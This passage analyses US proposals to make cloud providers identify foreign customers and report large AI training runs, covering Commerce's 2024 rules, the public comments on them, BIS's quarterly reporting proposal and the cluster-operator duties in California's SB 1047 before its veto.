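| Developing a program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports from and about foreign resellers and customers | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
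| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the low total falls to $270,672, which Commerce used as the bottom of its published range.

The high total is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because it covers more firms. For the cost of checking customers, Commerce assumed that each check takes a manager about 20 minutes and costs $39, and that each firm opens between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that need a check. A thousand is very low for a large provider, and Commerce believed that four large providers dominated the market. At $39 per check, a provider that opened a million such accounts a year would pay about $39 million, compared with about $39,000 in Commerce's high estimate.

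Commerce estimated that the proposed rule would cost the government $409,200, enough for 4,000 hours of work, or about two full-time employees. The formula printed next to that figure is based on two people each spending ten hours reviewing each of 500 notifications, which comes to 10,000 hours and just over $1 million. Commerce said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits.

### The comments

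The public had until April 29, 2024 to comment in docket DOC-2021-0007, and several trade associations and advocacy groups filed on the last day.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought Commerce's cost estimate was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey of global banks in which a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The comparison is unfair, because a review that takes at least a month is plainly not the check a bank does when someone opens an ordinary account. The survey also came from Fenergo, a company that sells software for such reviews. A more useful figure came from one of the coalition's members, which estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. Commerce had allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, and nothing for rebuilding the sign-up system.

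Commerce had anticipated some of these concerns. It believed that many providers already collected most of the data, and its proposal would have let resellers adopt the identity-check program of the provider they rented from. That option would have helped small resellers more than small providers that ran their own machines.

Much of the cost depended on how widely the rule applied. Commerce wanted an "expansive" definition of cloud infrastructure, including content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, and proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic. The coalition objected that customers generally cannot run their own software on these services, as Commerce's own definition required. It feared that the rule would reach blogs and virtual private networks, and in effect require everyone to get "a license to use the Internet." The Motion Picture Association,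 whose member studios have an interest in knowing who runs pirate websites, wanted an even broader rule. In a 2022 comment cited by the coalition, it counted domain registration, online advertising and payment processing as cloud infrastructure. Almost none of these services could train a large AI model, and Egan and Heim's proposal would have excluded them because it applied only above a very high computing threshold.

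#### Privacy and legal authority

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but thought Americans would end up having to show passports or green cards to prove their status. It argued that a driver's license does not prove that someone is a US person, because foreign visitors can get one. The group overlooked that the rule counted anyone located in the United States, including visitors, as a US person. Still, a license does not show where its holder currently is, so a cautious provider might have asked for a passport anyway. The group wanted providers to destroy Americans' documents promptly after checking them. It thought keeping records on every foreign customer for two years was out of proportion to the risk, and warned that the records would attract hackers.

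Both the Center for Democracy & Technology and CCIA saw a conflict between the proposed rule and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need. CCIA added that sixteen American states had broad privacy laws of their own. Commerce answered that the data were either unprotected or covered by exemptions, which it did not name. The most obvious exemption, for processing data to meet a legal duty, would not have applied, because the GDPR recognizes only duties under European or member-state law. Providers would have had to argue that they had a legitimate interest in complying with the American rule, and a European court might have disagreed.

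CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argued that Commerce was exceeding its authority under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings with a foreign interest, because providers would have to collect data about purely American accounts to find the foreign ones. The weakness of this argument is that ordinary sanctions, which rest on the same act, also require a company to check all its customers to find any who are on the list. But sanctions rules do not usually require a company to record how it checked everyone, so a court could have found that the cloud rule went further.

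#### Lost business and false identities

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that a foreign company unwilling to disclose its owners could rent from a provider outside the United States. It expected American providers to lose business customers in particular, because the names of a private company's owners are often confidential. CCIA predicted that providers would stop offering free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic, if they had to check each user's identity. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called the proposal a threat to online free speech and commerce. None of the three groups estimated how many customers would leave. The risk of losing customers was probably greatest for small hosting accounts, which are easy to move, and smaller for clusters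 of advanced chips, which few providers could supply.

Opponents' main evidence that the checks would fail was a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the president. The panel concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers, and that the market in stolen identities would grow to meet demand. CCIA also cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hides its attacks behind hijacked routers and cameras, so it doesn't need to rent a server. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), citing the same panel, asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order itself.

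The panel's members came from the industry that would bear the cost, and they acknowledged in their report that nobody had briefed them on any rigorous study comparing the options. That gives reason to doubt the panel's confidence as well as Commerce's. Supporters who had commented in the earlier round wanted wide coverage so that the rule would catch more hackers. Records can also be useful when customers use stolen identities. Commerce wanted them partly so that investigators could trace an attack afterward, and a customer with a false name still leaves payment details and access times. These may lead only to a stolen card and a hijacked router, but they can also link one attack to another.

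### Bank checks and the ownership register

ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) traced the idea of customer checks to laws against money laundering. The law firm commentary by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, likened the 2024 proposal to the duties of financial companies. The model was section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which told the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. Banks have had to follow the resulting rules since October 2003. Commerce took over their structure and some of their wording, including the "reasonable belief" test, but changed several important details:

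| | Banks | Cloud providers under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity to verify | Every new customer | Foreign customers and foreign owners |
| Date of birth | Required for individuals | Not required |
| Identification number | Required, such as a tax or passport number | Not required |
| Company owners | 25 percent of the equity, plus one person in control (added by a later rule) | 25 percent, or substantial control |
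| Keeping identity data | Five years after the account closes | Two years after closure or last use |
| Oversight | Regular visits by examiners | Annual certification, with inspections as Commerce chose |

A bank checks every customer, so it can use one procedure without first working out who is foreign. It also collects an identification number and a date of birth, which make it much easier to tell apart two people with the same name. Commerce made its rule look lighter by limiting the checks to foreigners and dropping the number, but this left providers with the harder task of determining who was foreign, and with less information to do it. Banks must also compare new customers with any government list of terrorists that the Treasury designates. Commerce's cost analysis mentioned checks against lists of known hackers, but the text of the rule did not require any.

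Checking a company's owners was harder still, because most American states do not record them. On January 1, 2021, Congress tried to fix this by passing the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. Anyone who held at least 25 percent of a company or had substantial control over it counted as an owner. The register opened on January 1, 2024, four weeks before Commerce published its proposal. Cloud providers had no right to use it, although banks could get access with a customer's consent. Federal agencies could use it for national security work, so Commerce might have been able to check what a provider had reported.

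In March 2025, the Treasury issued an interim final rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners under the Corporate Transparency Act. The Treasury had originally expected about 32 million companies to report, and the exemption removed well over 99 percent of them. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and even they no longer had to name their American owners. Congress did not repeal the act, which lets the Treasury exempt whole classes of companies if it finds that their reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to security and law enforcement agencies. A foreign AI developer that rents computing power through a Delaware company therefore does not have to tell the Treasury that it owns the company.

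## The 2024 proposed rule: reports on AI training by foreign customers

Section 7.308 of Commerce's proposal would have implemented the AI part of Biden's 2023 order. It would have required American cloud providers to tell Commerce whenever they knew that a foreign customer's rental could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for hacking. Like the order, it would have required only reports and set no limit on the size of model a foreigner could train.

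### What a provider would have had to report

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the proposed text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposal required providers to report every "covered transaction", meaning any deal with or for a foreigner that "could result" in the training of a reportable model. A deal that was not covered at first became covered if a later change made such training possible.

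Commerce gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a provider's machines, and the model's specifications make it reportable.
- A provider invests in a foreign company partly by giving it cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the company will use them to train a reportable model.
- An American company is training a model for a foreign client when changes to the training, or new findings about the model, make it reportable.
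- An American company trains a reportable model for a foreign client on machines in somebody else's building. The company has to report, not the landlord.

In all four, the American company has seen the specifications, is doing the training itself, or already has reason to suspect what the customer intends. None covers the ordinary case of a customer who rents chips without saying what they are for.

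The deadlines were short:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Provider to Commerce, about its own customer | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider learns of it |
| Foreign reseller to provider, about the reseller's customer | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider or reseller learns of it |
| Provider to Commerce, passing on a reseller's report | 30 days after the transaction |
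| Answers to Commerce's follow-up questions | 15 days after the request |
| Correction of a report that was wrong when filed | 15 days after the provider learns of the mistake |

The provider's 30-day deadline for passing on a reseller's report is flawed because it runs from the transaction, whether or not anyone knew about the training. If a customer signs with a reseller on March 1 and the reseller discovers on April 10 that the customer is training a large model, the reseller has until April 25 to tell the provider. But the provider's deadline passed on March 31.

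The first half of the report covered much the same details about the customer and its owners as the identity checks. The second half was about the training run. The provider had to give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and information on "training practices", which apparently included the type of chip, though that line is garbled. It also had to describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed the weights or source code.

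The provider had to certify that all this was "true, correct, and complete". Commerce could then ask for more information about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns.

A provider also had to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its foreign resellers complied. If it found evidence that a reseller had not complied, it had to demand an explanation and, if the problem continued, suspend the reseller. Failing to report, failing to suspend such a reseller and making a false statement to Commerce were violations, with the same penalties as for the identity checks.

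### A definition without a number

The proposed rule did not settle which models were reportable. A model had to either meet "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern", which Commerce did not explain. Biden's order had defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security. A reportable model also had to have capabilities that could help with hacking. The listed uses included finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets, tricking people into giving up passwords or access, and spreading misinformation.

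Misinformation is an odd item on this list because the proposal elsewhere used "malicious cyber activity" to mean compromising a computer system, which a false news story does not do.

The definition did not specify an amount of training compute. Commerce planned to issue interpretive rules later, setting the technical conditions that would determine whether a model counted. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that these conditions "may include" a threshold for the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. It did not repeat the 10^26 figure that Biden had set as a stopgap.

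Commerce had a decent reason to leave the number out. Biden had told it to revise the conditions as technology changed, and a separate notice is easier to update than a regulation. But companies had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would cover. The legal form was also questionable. An agency can usually issue an interpretive rule without public comment because such a rule only explains an existing duty, but this one would have decided who had a duty at all. A provider could have argued in court that Commerce needed to take comments on the number as well.

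### What a provider would have had to know

The duty to report depended on "knowledge", which Commerce defined much as it does for export controls. A company has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. A regulator can infer that awareness when the company consciously disregards facts or willfully avoids them.

An exporter usually learns something about a buyer's plans during a sale. A cloud provider deliberately avoids looking at its customers' code and data, but it does so for privacy and security, not to avoid reporting, so calling this willful avoidance would be harsh. A provider that turned off its usage monitoring the week after the rule took effect would find that charge harder to rebut.

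The definition also fits badly with the words "could result". A provider had to be aware of a high probability that a rental *could* result in a large training run. Almost any rental of enough chips could result in one, even if the customer would probably use the chips for something else.

Commerce made the standard even less certain by writing in the preamble that failing to report would be a violation when a provider "knows or should know" of a covered transaction. A careless provider might miss what it should have known without consciously avoiding the facts. Commerce asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a reportable model, but proposed none itself.

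The proposed rule would have required each provider to describe, in a yearly certification, the tools it used to detect large training runs and its procedures for identifying the foreign customers conducting them. It did not order providers to monitor their customers' work, and it set no minimum standard for the tools. A provider could presumably have answered that it had no such tools, though Commerce might then have picked it for an inspection.

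Commerce seems not to have thought much about detection when it estimated the rule's costs. It included no separate sum for building or running detection tools. For handling the reports, it allowed a day to a week of a manager's time per year, plus some legal advice. It applied this cost only to the roughly half of providers it thought had a foreign reseller, although a provider without resellers could have foreign customers of its own.

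Providers that earned an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved anti-abuse program would still have had to report training runs, as CCIA (2024) pointed out. This makes some sense because a program that is good at catching hackers may give Commerce no information about a customer training a model. But the exemption also covered the yearly certification, so an exempt provider would have had to report training runs but not explain to Commerce how it looked for them. To fill in the form, it would also have needed to know which of its large customers were foreign and who owned them.

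### From reservation to report

Suppose Commerce had finalized the rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations and no condition on cluster size. On March 1, a French company signs a contract with an American provider to rent 60,000 H100 chips at one site for 90 days, starting April 1.

The provider knows who the customer is, how many chips it wants and when, but may not know whether the chips are for training a model, running a finished chatbot or running a large scientific simulation. It has to infer the purpose from the order. A fixed booking of 90 days suggests training rather than running a chatbot, which needs chips for as long as it has users.

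The provider also has to infer whether the customer is planning one large training run or several small ones. At full speed, the chips could do about 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a single run would pass the threshold at any utilization above 22 percent. If the customer instead trained four equal models at 40 percent utilization, each would take about 4.6 × 10^25 operations and none would be reportable, although the bill would be the same as for a single run.

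A cautious provider would file a report without trying to settle the question, because the rental could result in a reportable model. It would file by March 16, two weeks before the customer started using the chips. Most of the first half of the form is easy to complete, except for the log of IP addresses, which hardly exists yet. For the second half, the provider can take the dates and the type of chip from the contract and estimate the number of operations. It has to ask the customer about training practices, the protection of its weights and past breaches. If the French company refuses to answer, the provider cannot honestly certify that its report is complete, and the proposal included no instructions for that case.

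At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the contract is worth about $259 million, and the provider could face a civil fine of up to twice that amount for not reporting it.

Suppose instead that the customer had said it only wanted to run a chatbot, and the provider had believed it and not filed a report. In late April, the provider notices steady load and internal traffic, which are typical of training. A chatbot would usually be busier by day than by night and would exchange data with its users. The provider again has to infer purpose from usage, this time from machine data that it may not collect. If it concludes that the customer is probably training a large model, its 15 days to file start.

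If the provider did file in March and Commerce asked on April 20 who would have access to the finished weights, the provider would have until May 5 to answer. If the customer then extended the booking by 60 days in May, the run would be much larger than reported. The provider apparently would not have to tell Commerce about the extension unless Commerce asked, because the duty to correct applied only to reports that were inaccurate when filed.

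The training continues throughout, because nothing in section 7.308 allowed Commerce to stop it.

### Vague definitions and customers' secrets

The proposal as a whole drew 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The cloud companies mostly wanted to collect and report less. Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024). Amazon Web Services raised security concerns (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*).

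Several groups thought the definition of a reportable model was too broad, though they disagreed about much else. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two researchers at Georgetown's CSET, thought it would cover any model able to write computer code, which most recent language models could do. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that even a model that only produced text or pictures would qualify, because the list of cyber uses included misinformation and tricking people. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* warned that Commerce might receive reports on nearly every foreign party training a model.

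The definition of training was just as wide, covering any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. SIIA (2024), the software trade body, pointed out that this might include fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, which thousands of ordinary businesses do, a developer trains a finished model a little further to adjust it. SIIA also feared that the words "could result" would force providers to question almost anyone who bought computing power.

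Commerce could have answered that the later notice would narrow all this down. That reply is fair on the size of the models, but it relies on a notice nobody had seen, and it doesn't address the phrase "could result".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed the most practical fix, which was for providers to report any foreign customer that used 10^26 operations within a limited period, such as three months, on chips in the export-control category for the most advanced AI processors. Providers would report only the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure, because they normally couldn't see anything else. At 40 percent utilization, a customer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Biden's interim threshold required a cluster of at least 50,000, so the Chamber's version would have covered some customers that Biden's left out. It would still have missed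 a customer that reached 10^26 operations by using 20,000 chips for five months.

BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, also favored a threshold of 10^26. It acknowledged that a threshold would cover large customers who were not training AI, since providers could not tell the difference, and would miss powerful smaller models. Feldgoise and Dohmen likewise called a compute threshold imperfect but probably the best option. They added that developers were finding ways to train with less computing power and could split a training run between several providers.

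#### Looking inside the workload

Even with a threshold, providers would have struggled to get the information the rule required. The USCBC (2024), which represents American companies doing business in China, objected that providers generally have no access to their customers' models and cannot judge what those models can do. Customers put sensitive data on rented machines because the provider does not look at it. CCIA (2024) and ten other associations told Commerce in a joint letter that the reporting duty was "not practically implementable" because providers did not readily have the required information on training or security practices.

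The proposed text did not require providers to inspect customers' work, although some of these comments implied that it did. A provider can estimate how much computing a customer used from the bill. The complaint is much stronger for security practices and past breaches, which usage data does not reveal.

BSA proposed that customers report instead of providers. A developer knows more about its model than its cloud provider does. But Commerce would have had trouble enforcing the duty against a company with no presence in the United States, while it could have fined the provider. A workable compromise might have been to have the provider report the customer and the amount of computing, and to have the contract require the customer to answer questions about the model.

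#### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, posed a serious legal problem for the proposed rule. Salgado and Litt (2024) explained in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the act forbids companies offering computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer information to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena. The act's description of these companies closely matches Commerce's definition of a cloud provider. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been the chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, so neither was likely to oppose government requests for data on principle.

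Commerce relied on the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Salgado and Litt argued that the act's general powers do not override a later and more specific law, and that Congress could have made an exception for presidential emergencies but did not. They found no mention of the conflict in the proposal. The GNI (2024), a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, made the same objection, as did most of the trade associations.

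The Stored Communications Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so a provider might have written consent into its contracts. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought the Act's exceptions did not apply, and a court might well doubt that consent is genuine when a regulation leaves the customer no other way to rent computing power. The consent argument is more plausible for a company that negotiates a contract for a huge cluster than for someone who ticks a box.

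The Center for Democracy & Technology suggested that Commerce drop the reports or limit them to providers outside the act. The government could still demand records with a subpoena in a criminal investigation, or with a national security letter in a terrorism or espionage case. Those tools work once an investigator has a suspect, but Commerce wanted the reports because it did not know which foreign customers were training large models.

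#### What the reports were for

Feldgoise and Dohmen asked why Commerce wanted to monitor the training of models and not their use. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta had already trained and released, so there was no training run of their own for a cloud provider to report. Commerce argued that hackers might rent large clusters to train models for automating attacks, but a gang that can download a capable model has little reason to spend millions training one. Still, providers can spot training much more easily than misuse of a finished model, which may need only a few chips. Monitoring for misuse would also mean looking more closely at customers' work, which providers objected to most.

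Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted Commerce to name any other worries it had about foreign AI. They supported the identity checks but advised against any AI reporting until allies had agreed to similar rules, because foreign developers could switch to non-American providers and allied governments might resent reports on their companies. The Chamber and the joint letter proposed limiting the reports to customers from countries of concern. This would have excluded the French company in the example, but it would have given a Chinese developer more reason to rent through a company in a friendly country.

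SIIA warned that BIS would receive so many irrelevant reports that it would struggle to find the important ones. Like BSA, the Chamber and the joint letter, it asked Commerce to separate the AI reports from the identity checks and give the reports more thought. Commerce never issued a final rule, so it never formally answered these comments.

### Whether any run would have been reported

The number of reports would have depended almost entirely on the threshold, which the proposed rule left out. A threshold of 10^26 operations would probably have produced no reports in 2024. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released that July, in one of the largest training runs with a published figure. That run would not have needed a report at any threshold, because Meta is American and trained the model on its own machines.

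Foreign developers with published figures were much further from the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. On that basis:

| Model | Developer | Operations | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 3.8 × 10^24 | Rented from Amazon |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek, China | 3.3 × 10^24 | Its own cluster |
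| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot, China | 3.0 × 10^24 | Owner not disclosed |

Falcon 180B is the kind of case Commerce had in mind, a large model that a foreign state-backed institute trained on Amazon's cloud. Its training used about one twenty-sixth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. If Commerce had set the threshold at 10^24, Amazon would have had to report a run of this size. The rule would not have required a report on DeepSeek-V3 at any threshold, because DeepSeek didn't rent from an American provider.

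The first models widely thought to have passed 10^26 operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, appeared in early 2025. Grok 3 would not have been reportable, since xAI is American and trained it in its own data center. Foreign developers may have passed the threshold since then, but even those that publish the size of their models and training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, may not say whose chips they used. Commerce would have learned this from a report under section 7.308 if the chips belonged to an American cloud provider.

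## Proposals to cover domestic training: computing cluster reports and California's SB 1047

Commerce's proposed rule on foreign customers would not have covered the American companies that trained most of the largest models known in 2024. Biden's October 2023 order dealt with domestic training separately, through reports from developers of large models and from anyone who held a large computing cluster. BIS collected some of this information in 2024 and proposed to collect it every quarter. In August 2024, California's legislature went further and passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down the computing resources those customers were using.

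### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or had shown that they intended to, had to report their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cloud provider with a large enough cluster therefore had to report it even if it never trained a model.

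Section 4.2(b) set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data center.

The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to keep American industry able to supply the military, was better suited to covering domestic training than the emergency powers behind the rules on foreign customers, because it requires neither a foreign party nor a declared emergency. It lets the president demand information from "any person" "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so Commerce could send a questionnaire without first writing a rule.

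On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the survey as a pilot. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, connected it with a White House statement that month about reporting already under way.

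The survey was mandatory, unlike the draft rule on foreign customers that Commerce published three days later. But BIS chose the recipients because they developed models. Google both develops models and rents out chips, but a company that only rented out chips would apparently not have received the survey. BIS did not name the companies or say how many there were, and the act forbids publishing their answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense.

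### The proposal for quarterly reports

BIS published its proposal to make the reporting regular in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. An American company or individual would have had to notify BIS by email if, in the past quarter or the next six months, they did or planned either of the following:

- Conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations.
- Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with network links of over 300 gigabits per second.

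BIS had raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all machines be in one data center, so two linked sites might have counted as one cluster. It also excluded sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some arithmetic and doubles its advertised speed. BIS still did not specify the number of bits, so the threshold remained about 101,000 H100s for 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 for 8-bit.

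The notifications would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, because 10^26 operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Commerce had expected its January proposal on foreign customers to affect at least 25 firms and possibly 1,837.

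The public had until October 11 to comment. BIS particularly wanted views on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the sensitive answers. In *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, Wilson Sonsini warned clients that companies that had completed the January survey would also have to submit quarterly updates. It also noted that BIS might use the answers to decide whether to fund developing certain models.

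BIS had to justify the reporting requirements as support for the defense industry. It argued that makers of military equipment increasingly relied on AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. This argument works well for cluster reports, since counting the country's large computers is much like an ordinary industry survey, but it is harder to apply to test results on whether a model helps terrorists make biological weapons. Thea Rozman Kendler, the Commerce official who signed the proposal, described its purpose more broadly, as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research" (Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*). BIS never issued a final rule.

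### Knowing who owns a cluster and who trains on it

The September proposal was far easier for cloud providers to follow than the January one, because a provider knows whether it owns 101,000 chips and can report that without investigating its customers. But BIS would have learned almost nothing about how customers used the chips.

Suppose that in April 2025 a provider was planning to open a cluster of 110,000 H100s in September. It would have notified BIS by April 15. BIS's questions had to cover training activities, model weights, red-team tests and other matters of safety or national security. A provider that trained no models could have answered most of them with "not applicable". The required topics did not include the cluster's location and computing power, even though Biden's order specifically required that information, but BIS was free to add questions. Once the cluster was open,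 the provider could have rented it to a different customer every month and still truthfully confirmed each quarter that it had nothing new to report.

Only American companies would have had to report their own training runs. The table shows who would have reported a run above both thresholds, assuming Commerce had also chosen 10^26 operations for its rule on foreign customers.

| Who trains, and where | September 2024 proposal | January 2024 proposal |
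|---|---|---|
| American developer on its own cluster | Developer reports the run and the cluster | No report |
| American developer on a cluster rented from an American provider | Developer reports the run, provider reports the cluster | No report |
| Foreign developer on a cluster rented from an American provider | Provider reports the cluster, nobody reports the run | Provider reports the customer and the run |
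| Foreign developer on its own cluster abroad | No report | No report |

The two proposals would have complemented each other fairly well. If a foreign developer rented through a Delaware subsidiary, for instance, the subsidiary would have been an American company with its own duty to report the run. BIS would also have known from a list of large clusters where a run of this size could take place. If a provider reported a huge cluster and nobody reported training on it, BIS could have asked why. But the September proposal relied on American developers to report their own runs, and it did not require providers to notice when one failed to do so.

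### California's duties for cluster operators

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have given the provider that duty. It was mainly about developers, who would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. But one section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to anyone operating a cluster that met roughly the same definition as in Biden's order. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", the operator needed written procedures to:

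- record the customer's identity, means of payment, email address, phone number and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check the information and repeat the assessment before each later use of that size
- keep the IP addresses from which the customer used the cluster, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
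- be able to promptly shut down any resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties would have applied to American and foreign customers alike, so operators would not have had to determine which customers were foreign. Operators would have had to provide records only if the attorney general asked for them, and would not have had to file reports. A company training on its own cluster would have had no customer to check, but it would have had duties as a developer.

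A covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours of H100 time:

10^26 operations ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 70 million hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. If the price fell below about $1.43, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the model would no longer be covered. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a group of technology trade associations, objected that cloud providers negotiate special prices and discounts, so an average price means little. The objection is fair, especially for the largest deals, where a discount could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

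The bill's definition of a covered model would also have brought in smaller customers, because it included any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. Renting 20,000 H100s for 60 days, at about 4 × 10^25 operations and $58 million, would have been enough. Read literally, the bill would have required checks on such a customer if the chips were part of a large enough cluster.

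The shutdown duty came closest to making providers enforcers. The March version required operators to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text kept the requirement but did not specify when an operator had to shut down or who could order a shutdown. A court could presumably have ordered one, since the attorney general could ask for an injunction. The bill required developers, but not cluster operators, to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, even though an operator might have been cutting off a model that a hospital was using.

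An operator would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. These fines would have been small compared with a $140 million rental, although a large provider might have worried more about the publicity or an injunction.

An earlier version also required operators to publish uniform prices, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) recorded in June. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the cloud and many of the leading models, and so could give better deals to their own partners. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill.

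### The arguments and the veto

Wiener defended the customer checks as a way to stop "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries" from misusing AI. Supporters otherwise said little about them, and most of the public argument was about developers' liability. The best argument for the checks is probably that a dangerous developer is unlikely to write a safety plan and send it to the attorney general, but its cloud provider would at least know that somebody had rented a very large cluster.

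The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised concerns about privacy and government power in *S.B. 1047* (2024), a letter about the March version. It objected that the bill did not explain how officials could demand customer records or a shutdown, which could lead to "troublesome government control" over lawful models. In partial response, the legislature let operators ask for a company's contact details instead of an individual's, but it added no procedure for demanding records. The Stored Communications Act would probably have been an obstacle here too, because this federal law also restricts what providers may give to state governments, and a state cannot override it.

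The California Chamber of Commerce and thirteen other groups, including the technology trade bodies CCIA and TechNet, called the checks intrusive. In CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024), sent on September 6, they complained that operators would have to predict customers' intentions and that customers might leave American cloud providers. They quoted an outdated version of the bill, which required operators to assess whether a customer would "deploy" a covered model. The final bill required operators to assess whether a customer would train one, which is easier to judge from the size and length of a booking. Operators would still have had to rely heavily on what customers told them.

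The warning about losing customers was weaker than for the federal identity checks, because California's checks would have affected only customers who needed a very large cluster. Those customers might not have avoided the checks by moving to a data center in Nevada, since nothing in the section limited it to clusters in California.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He mentioned that it covered "those providing the computing power" but gave no separate reason for rejecting their duties (Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024)). His main objection was that the bill singled out large and expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). He also wanted the rules to depend on whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive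 data (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). That may be a sensible way to regulate developers, but a cloud provider could not apply it because it usually does not know how a customer's model will be used.

### Later bills and state laws

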